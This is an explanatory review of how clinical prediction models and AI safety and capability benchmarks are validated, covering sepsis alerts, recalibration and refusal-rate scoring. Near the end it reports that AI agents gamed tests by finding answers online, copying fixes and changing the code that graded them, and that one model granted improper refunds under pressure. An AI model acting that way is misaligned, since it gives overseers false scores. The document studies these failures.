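But Gulati and colleagues label a model "harmful" if it falls short by even a tiny amount at a single threshold, including a threshold no doctor would use, and they acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic. They also compared models only with treating everyone and treating nobody. Doctors without a score usually do neither, so these results do not show how a model compares with their own judgement.

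### Recalibration in three steps

Gulati and colleagues then tried three ways of repairing the models, each changing more of the model than the last. All three use the log-odds of an event, which is the natural logarithm of its odds. A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and so log-odds of −1.39. A regression model calculates a patient's log-odds by adding an amount for each predictor to a fixed number, the *intercept*.

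Suppose a model puts 3,000 patients into three groups of 1,000 and predicts risks of 5%, 20% and 50%. It therefore predicts 750 events, but only 510 happen.

| Group | Original prediction | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2.9% | 6% | 6% |
| Middle | 20% | 12.3% | 15% | 15% |
| High | 50% | 35.9% | 30% | 30% |

The simplest repair is to change the intercept, which moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Subtracting 0.58 brings the predicted number of events down to 510. But it also lowers the low group's predicted risk from 5% to 2.9%, further from the observed 6%. A hospital that discharged patients with a predicted risk below 3% would now send home all 1,000 people in the low group, including 60 who have an event.

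The next step also corrects the slope. Researchers run a regression on the new patients with the model's original log-odds as the only predictor. In this example, they use the results to adjust each patient's log-odds, multiplying by 0.65 and then subtracting 0.85. The high group's original predicted risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, so its new log-odds are −0.85, or a risk of 30%. The predictions are now less extreme and match the observed risks in all three groups.

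Neither change alters how the model ranks patients. *Refitting* can, because it estimates a new weight for each predictor. Backus and colleagues did this when they derived new weights for HEART. Refitting requires more data than the other two methods, and a small dataset can lead to overfitting again.

The table shows the share of Gulati and colleagues' 132 validations in which the model was harmful, before and after each repair.

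| Version of the model | At half the event rate | At the event rate | At twice the event rate | Anywhere in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| New intercept | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| New intercept and slope | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| Refitted | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

Changing the intercept reduced the calibration error by a median of 56%, and changing both the intercept and the slope reduced it by 93%. Refitting brought little further improvement. Updating worked especially well for models of acute coronary syndromes. With a new intercept and slope, only one of their 28 validations still showed harm at any of the three main thresholds.

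The researchers updated each model and tested it on the same patients, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small when only the intercept and slope are adjusted, since those are just two numbers, but could be larger when the model is refitted. A hospital also needs records of its own patients' outcomes before it can recalibrate a model. Wessler and colleagues suggest continually recalibrating models to local patients.

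### How rarely researchers test scores

Many scores are never externally validated. The 2015 review estimated that a new model had a 16% chance of being externally validated by different researchers within five years. In the Tufts registry, 58% of models had no external validations, while one score for heart surgery had 94. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population* reports that 36% of such models had been externally validated and 19% had been validated by independent researchers.

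In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 109 articles from all fields of medicine, published between 1995 and 2020, that introduced new regression models. They searched for later studies citing these articles and found external validations of the models from 18 articles (17%). The probability of external validation within ten years was 16%, allowing for some models still being new. Citation searches miss some studies, so the true figure may be higher.

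Other researchers cannot test a model without knowing exactly how to calculate it. Only 34% of the articles gave the full formula, although some others provided a points table or chart. Models that came with any of these were about four times as likely to be externally validated at any given time.

Impact studies were much rarer. Only one of the 109 articles presented a model that later had any. Both studies of that model reported better outcomes, but neither was randomised. The estimated probability of an impact study within ten years was 1% (interval 0% to 4%), so HEART is unusual in having had them.

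Doctors have used some of these models despite the lack of evidence. Arshi and colleagues asked the developers whether doctors were using their models, and received answers about 34 of the 109 articles. Doctors had used the models from 17 of those articles, typically at about five sites. Only four of the 17 models had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact study. Developers whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, but even if doctors had used none of the other models, the 17 are about one in six of the full sample.

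## Repeated local checks and predictions that change outcomes, 2019 to 2025

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, before independent researchers published a thorough test of it in 2021. The model performed poorly, which added to a dispute about whether hospitals should rely on external validation or test each model repeatedly on their own patients. Both kinds of test can mislead once a model is in use, because doctors who act on a prediction may change the outcome.

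### The Epic sepsis model

About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Prompt treatment can save lives, but the early symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model to warn doctors of sepsis sooner. Epic built the model, a logistic regression, on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software uses the patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

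Karandeep Singh and other Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model produced alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. The model caught 33% of the cases, whereas picking 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 18%. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's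 first alert.

Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of American public health agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

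Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

### Scores that follow doctors' suspicions

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The Epic model uses antibiotics as a predictor, so the score rises and an alert appears at 12.20. At three o'clock the patient's results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A validation study would count the alert as a correct warning more than two hours ahead, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem researchers call *label leakage*.

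In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much a sepsis model's accuracy depended on its later scores. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, discarding more of the later scores each time. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

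| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model was no better than picking patients at random before doctors had begun to act. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model's data reflected doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

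Leakage probably does not explain all of the Epic model's fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because a patient's record also contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, demographics and similar data but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the definition of sepsis to 0.51 before treatment. If the Epic model lost the same 0.09 for lack of information, leakage would account for the other 0.06.

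The calculation may also have understated the model's performance because it used each patient's highest score. Patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours. Many patients without sepsis therefore had more chances to reach a high score, which could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

Even a warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may be too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which developers often train models to predict.

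### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that combines many small decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. When they measured it against the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

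The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even when each site had its own threshold, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises that early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there.

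The AUC also depends on how researchers define sepsis and whom they include. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals without showing doctors the scores. On the same 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. In two-thirds of these encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, presumably because these patients were more alike.

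Most of these figures use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got an AUC of 0.86 this way with an untuned version at three hospitals in the Boston area. They then checked, for each hour of a patient's stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse faces when deciding how to respond to an alert. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after each one to spare staff. Simulated muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later true one.

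Other studies found a smaller drop when they assessed every score. For example, Wong and colleagues report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues' method may be harsher because it compares only patients at the same hour of their stay. Their hospitals also had not tuned the model.

There is little evidence that the Epic model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues identify one study with a possible improvement in outcomes. It compared patients before and after alerts began, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who were looking harder for it may have found milder cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survived.

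### Local testing or external validation

Van Calster and colleagues regard any single validation as evidence about only one place and time. Some researchers go further and question whether a model needs to work in more than one place.

*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical hospital that builds a model to predict a contagious infection among its patients. The model helps staff prevent outbreaks there but fails when a rural hospital adopts it, because only the original hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the original hospital to stop using the model. They add that demanding models that work everywhere often leads to models that perform poorly at many sites instead of well at one.

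Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that some models should not be expected to work equally well everywhere. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital relies partly on how hospitals deliver care, so they would want an explanation if it were equally accurate in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

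Under their proposal, *recurring local validation*, a hospital first tests a model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording the scores without showing them to doctors, and tunes the model on the results. Once the model is in use, the hospital repeats the tests at intervals. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, suggests that external validation may not be necessary.

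*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff and full of very sick patients. An external validation from the year before could not have detected either problem.

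Other researchers still consider external validation essential. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, argues that doctors cannot rely on such tools without tests across diverse settings. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) refer to the importance of external validation in the subtitle of their editorial on the Michigan study, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*.

A hospital choosing between products needs evidence before it has installed any of them. Small hospitals also have too few cases to test a model precisely. A hospital that treats 100 patients with sepsis a year and tests its model every three months will have about 25 cases per test. If it measured an AUC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.86, so the hospital could easily miss a serious decline in the model's performance.

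Independent researchers may also question assumptions that a hospital and its supplier share. If Michigan had included every score up to discharge in its tests, it would have found an AUC of about 0.87, and repeating the test every month would have given the same inflated result. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several centres can show whether a model works at a new institution.

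The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because neither thinks one good result elsewhere is enough. The 2021 Michigan study was both an external validation of Epic's model and a local validation for Michigan. Wong and colleagues ran an external validation at four health systems and concluded that every hospital should also test the model locally.

Youssef and colleagues would let a hospital rely on a good local result even if nobody had shown that the model worked elsewhere, while supporters of external validation would also want independent evidence. Local tuning makes that evidence harder to define because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model. Outside researchers can then test only the tuning procedure, by checking whether hospitals that follow it usually end up with a useful model.

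How much tuning helps is unclear. Wong and colleagues could not compare the tuned model with the original because all four of their sites had tuned it, and Tuttle and colleagues' AUC of 0.86 for the untuned version is within the range of the tuned ones. The case for local testing is stronger. Thresholds varied greatly between the four sites, and van Leeuwen and colleagues had shown that a model's AUC varies between settings however many times it has been validated. A hospital with enough cases would do best to choose a model using external evidence, then use its own data to set the threshold and watch for changes.

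### A useful warning that looks wrong

Silent testing shows what happens when doctors do not see the scores. Once doctors see them, their decisions affect the outcomes that researchers later use to judge the model.

This can make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after hospitals adopted the new version, but those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

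An accurate model can also look worse once doctors act on its predictions, because treatment prevents some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and a model correctly predicts how many in each risk group will have a dangerous complication under usual care. The hospital then turns on alerts for the high-risk group, and doctors give those patients a preventive treatment that cuts their risk from 40% to 10%.

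| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Events without alerts | Events with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 40% | 80 | 20 |
| Low risk | 800 | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 60 |

The alerts prevented 60 of the 120 events the model predicted, so the model now seems to overestimate risk. Among the patients it flags, 10% have an event instead of 40%. The AUC has fallen from 0.77 to 0.57 because the treated high-risk patients now have events nearly as rarely as everyone else. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch the model off, and those 60 events would no longer be prevented.

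Successful alerts probably do not explain the Epic model's poor results at Michigan. Kamran and colleagues report that the 2021 study, which found an AUC of 0.63, left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff. With those hospitalisations included, they found almost the same AUC, 0.62.

### A harmful prediction that looks right

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe the opposite problem with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer of them because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis, meaning those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours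 respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

In the following invented example, radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours but raises it from 20% to 40% in patients with fast-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the centre follows the model |
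|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 60% | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 200 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 400 |

The new policy causes 100 extra deaths within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Patients with fast-growing tumours now do even worse than the others, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But the centre might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and recalibrate it to predict 20%. The model would then be well calibrated and have a higher AUC than before, but patients would still die for lack of treatment.

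Real decisions can have the same structure. Doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. Futoma and colleagues point out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death there largely predicts which patients doctors will stop treating. If doctors used the model's predictions to decide when to stop treatment, they could help make those predictions come true.

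### When a rising AUC is a bad sign

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved mathematically that a model can harm patients and still discriminate as well as before, or better. They used a deliberately simple setting with two kinds of patient and one treatment, in which doctors had previously treated either everyone or nobody. After adopting the model, doctors treat only one of the two groups.

Care therefore changes for only one group, and the AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. The gap can widen because the policy helped the group with the better prognosis or because it harmed the group with the worse prognosis. The table gives the four possible cases.

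| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy policy is an example of the harm in the first row, and the useful alerts are an example of the benefit in the last row. In numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even with treatment effects of ordinary size. A high AUC measured before the model is introduced, even in an external validation, offers no protection against such harm.

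In this setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. Either doctors treat patients as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients whose outcome the treatment does not affect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong for a score like HEART. If doctors send more low-risk patients home and the rate of MACE stays the same, the score remains calibrated and those patients avoid a hospital stay. A model can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts if it reduces costs or side effects.

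Hospitals should also be cautious about using the table to judge their own models. Doctors rarely treat everyone or nobody, models use many predictors, and a new case mix can change the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging in retrospect whether a model may have caused harm. For new models, they, like Moons and colleagues, prefer an impact study that randomises caregivers.

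### Models that spoil their own data

Retraining a model at regular intervals can make these problems worse. In the example of the useful alerts, a hospital that retrained its model on the latest records would find a risk of only 10% in the high-risk group. If its doctors gave the preventive treatment only to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat nobody, and events would rise from 60 back to 120. The next retraining would put the group's risk at 40% again and treatment would resume, so each retrained model would be accurate for the previous period but wrong for the next.

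In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this process with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of events and measured its specificity, the share of patients without an event whom it did not flag. After one round of retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39%.

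Using one model can also distort the data for another. If doctors act on warnings of kidney injury, some patients who would have died survive, and their records no longer show the usual link between early signs of kidney trouble and death. In the simulations, a model for predicting death had 8% to 15% lower specificity if its developers built it after a kidney-injury model was in use. When a hospital used both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The treatment decisions were simulated, so the size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain.

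A hospital can limit the damage by recording which scores doctors saw and what they did in response. Developers can then try to predict a patient's risk without treatment, instead of the risk under whatever care doctors happened to give. As with outcome modelling, this requires comparable untreated patients, who become scarce if doctors follow the model consistently. (AI developers face a similar difficulty when they add safeguards in response to a worrying test.)

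Withholding the scores from some doctors would provide that comparison, but hospitals may be unwilling to do so once a model is part of routine care. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

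## AI risk and capability scores up to 2026: what they measure and what they leave unproved

The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model could compare its alerts with the patients who later developed sepsis. Most published AI scores have not been compared with real outcomes in this way. Testers measure how a model responds to prompts they prepared, and readers must judge what the result implies about real use.

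### From prompts to a score

Most AI scores come from the same procedure. Testers assemble a fixed set of prompts or tasks, run the model on them, and have a grader mark each response. Then they calculate the share of responses that passed and compare it with another model's share or with a threshold. For a capability score, the grader is often a program that checks the answer, and for a risk score it is usually another language model.

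*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical safety benchmark, AIR 2024, in detail. AIR 2024's developers took their list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. Each test is a single prompt and response. The grader, GPT-4o, gives a response 1 if the model refused, 0 if it complied and 0.5 if the response was ambiguous. The developers checked the grader against human judgement and found a kappa of 0.86, much higher than the 0.51 between ambulance nurses and senior doctors using HEART. The main result is the refusal rate, the share of responses that scored 1, so ambiguous responses count as failures.

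Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, refused 82.7% of all prompts. It ranked fourth among the 20 models on the leaderboard, just behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 82.8%. Haiku refused 97.8% of the prompts about self-harm. All 20 models' self-harm rates are multiples of 1/90, so this category probably has 90 prompts, of which Haiku refused 88.

Other benchmarks turn the rate into a grade. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), from the industry body MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, partly by comparison with a reference system. It includes hidden prompts, which developers cannot train their models to pass. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the instructions for grading a response from the rule for what counts as a violation, so MLCommons can change one without the other. Doctors can likewise move HEART's cut-off without changing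 how they award points.

Haiku's 97.8% describes its responses to about 90 prompts. Concluding from this score that Haiku rarely harms people at risk of self-harm requires several assumptions. One is that real users make roughly the same requests as those in the prompts, in roughly the same way. Another is that the grader passes only harmless responses and fails only harmful ones. A third is that the finished product behaves like the bare model, although it may have extra filters or tools. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

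A refusal rate on harmful prompts also leaves out false alarms. A model that refused every request would score 100%, just as a hospital that admitted everyone with chest pain would have perfect sensitivity. Some testers therefore add harmless prompts that sound dangerous and count how often the model refuses them.

### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They classed 170 (81%) as covering only risks that researchers knew and had defined in advance, such as insults about particular groups or familiar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Only two were designed to find kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate.

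They also found that 89% of the benchmarks used fixed data and 68% tested only single exchanges, although some harms develop over a long conversation. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About a third stated which risks they did not cover. One researcher first classified the benchmarks and another reviewed the classifications. The team describes the counts as indications of a trend, not precise measurements.

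A benchmark can test for predefined risks, record results as pass or fail, and still be sound. HEART also predicts one predefined outcome, and a patient either has a MACE or does not. But cardiologists count MACEs among real patients in the weeks after the score, whereas a benchmark failure happens inside the test. A benchmark with finer grades of severity would still need evidence that its failures correspond to harm outside the test.

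### Weighting failures by how common each request is

Yu and colleagues propose a first step from a benchmark towards real use. A model that often fails on a rare kind of request may cause less trouble than one that occasionally fails on a common kind. For each category of risk, they calculate

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

where prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. They take it from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. For self-harm, Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of the prompts, and 0.05% of real requests were about self-harm. Multiplying the two gives about 11 unrefused requests per million.

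Two of the four results they print for Haiku do not follow from this formula. In the table, all results are per million requests.

| Category | Share of real requests | Printed refusal rate | Printed result | Formula applied to printed figures | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.14% | 95.1% | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.79% | 80.6% | 11,500 | 1,530 | 1,200 |
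| Sexual content | 5.93% | 84.8% | 1,200 | 9,010 | 11,500 |

The paper's appendix gives the refusal rates the other way round, 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. With those rates, the formula produces both results printed in the main table, but each for the other category. The main table therefore seems to have swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results, but not their prevalences. The category with 11,500 unrefused requests per million is sexual content, not violence.

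The error does not affect the paper's main point. Haiku failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but the weighted frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000, mostly because requests for sexual content are much more common.

The weighting preserves the ranking of models within one category, but it can change the ranking when the categories are added together, contrary to what Yu and colleagues say. On a simple average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of prompts and the much smaller Llama 3 8B refused 83%. After weighting, Opus would fail to refuse about 20,000 requests per million and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refused more of the sexual content. Case mix affected TIMI's results in a similar way.

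These weighted figures do not measure how often harm occurs. A request for a love scene may count as sexual content in WildChat without resembling the benchmark's prompts, and answering it may harm nobody. WildChat's users may also differ from those of a given product. The method is like estimating a hospital's MACE rate from the number of patients in each HEART band, without following up any of them.

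The number of users can also affect a risk estimate. In a second example, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, 12.5% of responses from both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard for "good". The estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the GPT model because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the use and Claude 3%. Calculated from the published figures, the burden per inadequate interaction was lower for the GPT model, at 0.34 compared with 0.52. The total would help a health agency decide where to act first, but would mislead someone choosing between the two models.

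A third example converts a test failure rate into an expected yearly legal cost. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of prompts that used jailbreaks to request copyrighted text. The researchers multiplied this by the share of real requests that use jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

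The paper presents this estimate as an illustration, and every factor except the first is a rough stand-in. The award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest sums. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, as the paper's figures suggest, the ordinary average would be about 13 times as high, and so would the expected liability. The benchmark's 0.6% is therefore one of the less important uncertainties in the estimate.

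### Whether one score measures one thing

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a safety score measures a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They used results from HELM Safety, a suite run at Stanford University, and counted a response as a pass only if both of the suite's graders, two language models, gave it full marks. Four of the five datasets might measure the tendency to refuse, but on three of them models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

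Their data covered 81 models and 398 prompts. Of these prompts, 199 were direct harmful requests, 99 placed the request in a longer scenario and 100 asked for copyrighted text. They analysed the results with *item response theory*, which psychologists use to study exams. In its common form, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates able models from less able ones. If HarmBench measures one thing, a single θ for each model should predict its results on every kind of prompt.

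The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and used each version to predict the hidden ones. The best version with one ability per model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a version with separate abilities for the three kinds of prompt. The copyright prompts differed most from the others, probably because a model can reproduce a text only if it has memorised it. Without them, separate abilities raised the figure only from about 75% to 76%. One ability per model may therefore be enough for the remaining prompts for many purposes, although separate abilities predicted better in all five repetitions.

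Two models can get the same total even if only one of them complies with dangerous requests. A model that refused every dangerous request but passed only one copyright prompt would score 75%, as would a model that passed every copyright prompt but complied with a third of the dangerous requests.

The audit also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated ability. On 13 prompts, one company's models still passed significantly more often than the other's. When the researchers matched models separately on each kind of prompt, only one such prompt remained. This suggests that most of the 13 differences arose because one score mixed different behaviours, but the matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones, and models from one company are often variations on each other.

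A clinical score can combine measures of different things. HEART adds a doctor's impression to a blood test and a patient's age, and the total is useful because researchers compared it with what happened to patients. If no one has compared an AI benchmark's total with real outcomes, its meaning depends much more on what the benchmark's items have in common.

Safety rankings of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and got different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it came last at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents, labelling 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm gives a good score to any agent that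 fails to finish a harmful task, so some models may look safe because they are incompetent.

Another weakness of R-Judge, the benchmark that uses those records, is that a program can outscore some models by labeling every record unsafe. The benchmark's main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so this program would catch all of them and be right 53% of the time. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested. Similarly, a clinical score that labels every patient low-risk has a high negative predictive value when events are rare.

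### What agents did to earn their scores

Capability scores can also misstate what a model can do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should read the record of what an agent did as well as check whether it passed. They cite agents that found a benchmark's answers online, copied a software fix from the project's own history, or changed the code that graded them, all of which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low if a tool is missing or the grader rejects a correct answer.

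Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated passenger while following the airline's policy. They studied 13 agents and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

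These two figures imply that the agents reliably completed only about 2% of the faulty tasks. The researchers developed their method for finding faults on tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they may have been more likely to find faults in hard tasks than in easy ones. If so, part of the increase comes from how they searched. But they checked each task by hand, and later discovered that another team had found many of the same faults.

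The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores, responded differently when passengers pressed them to break the airline's policy. In the 13 sound tasks where this happened, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter more than the average score to an airline whose customers often argue.

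One objection to log analysis is that researchers should build better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Another objection is that reading long logs requires an AI grader, which may make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but argue that spotting one specified behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the grader's labels.

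There are reasons besides faulty tasks to distrust small differences between capability scores. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

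### The evaluation gap

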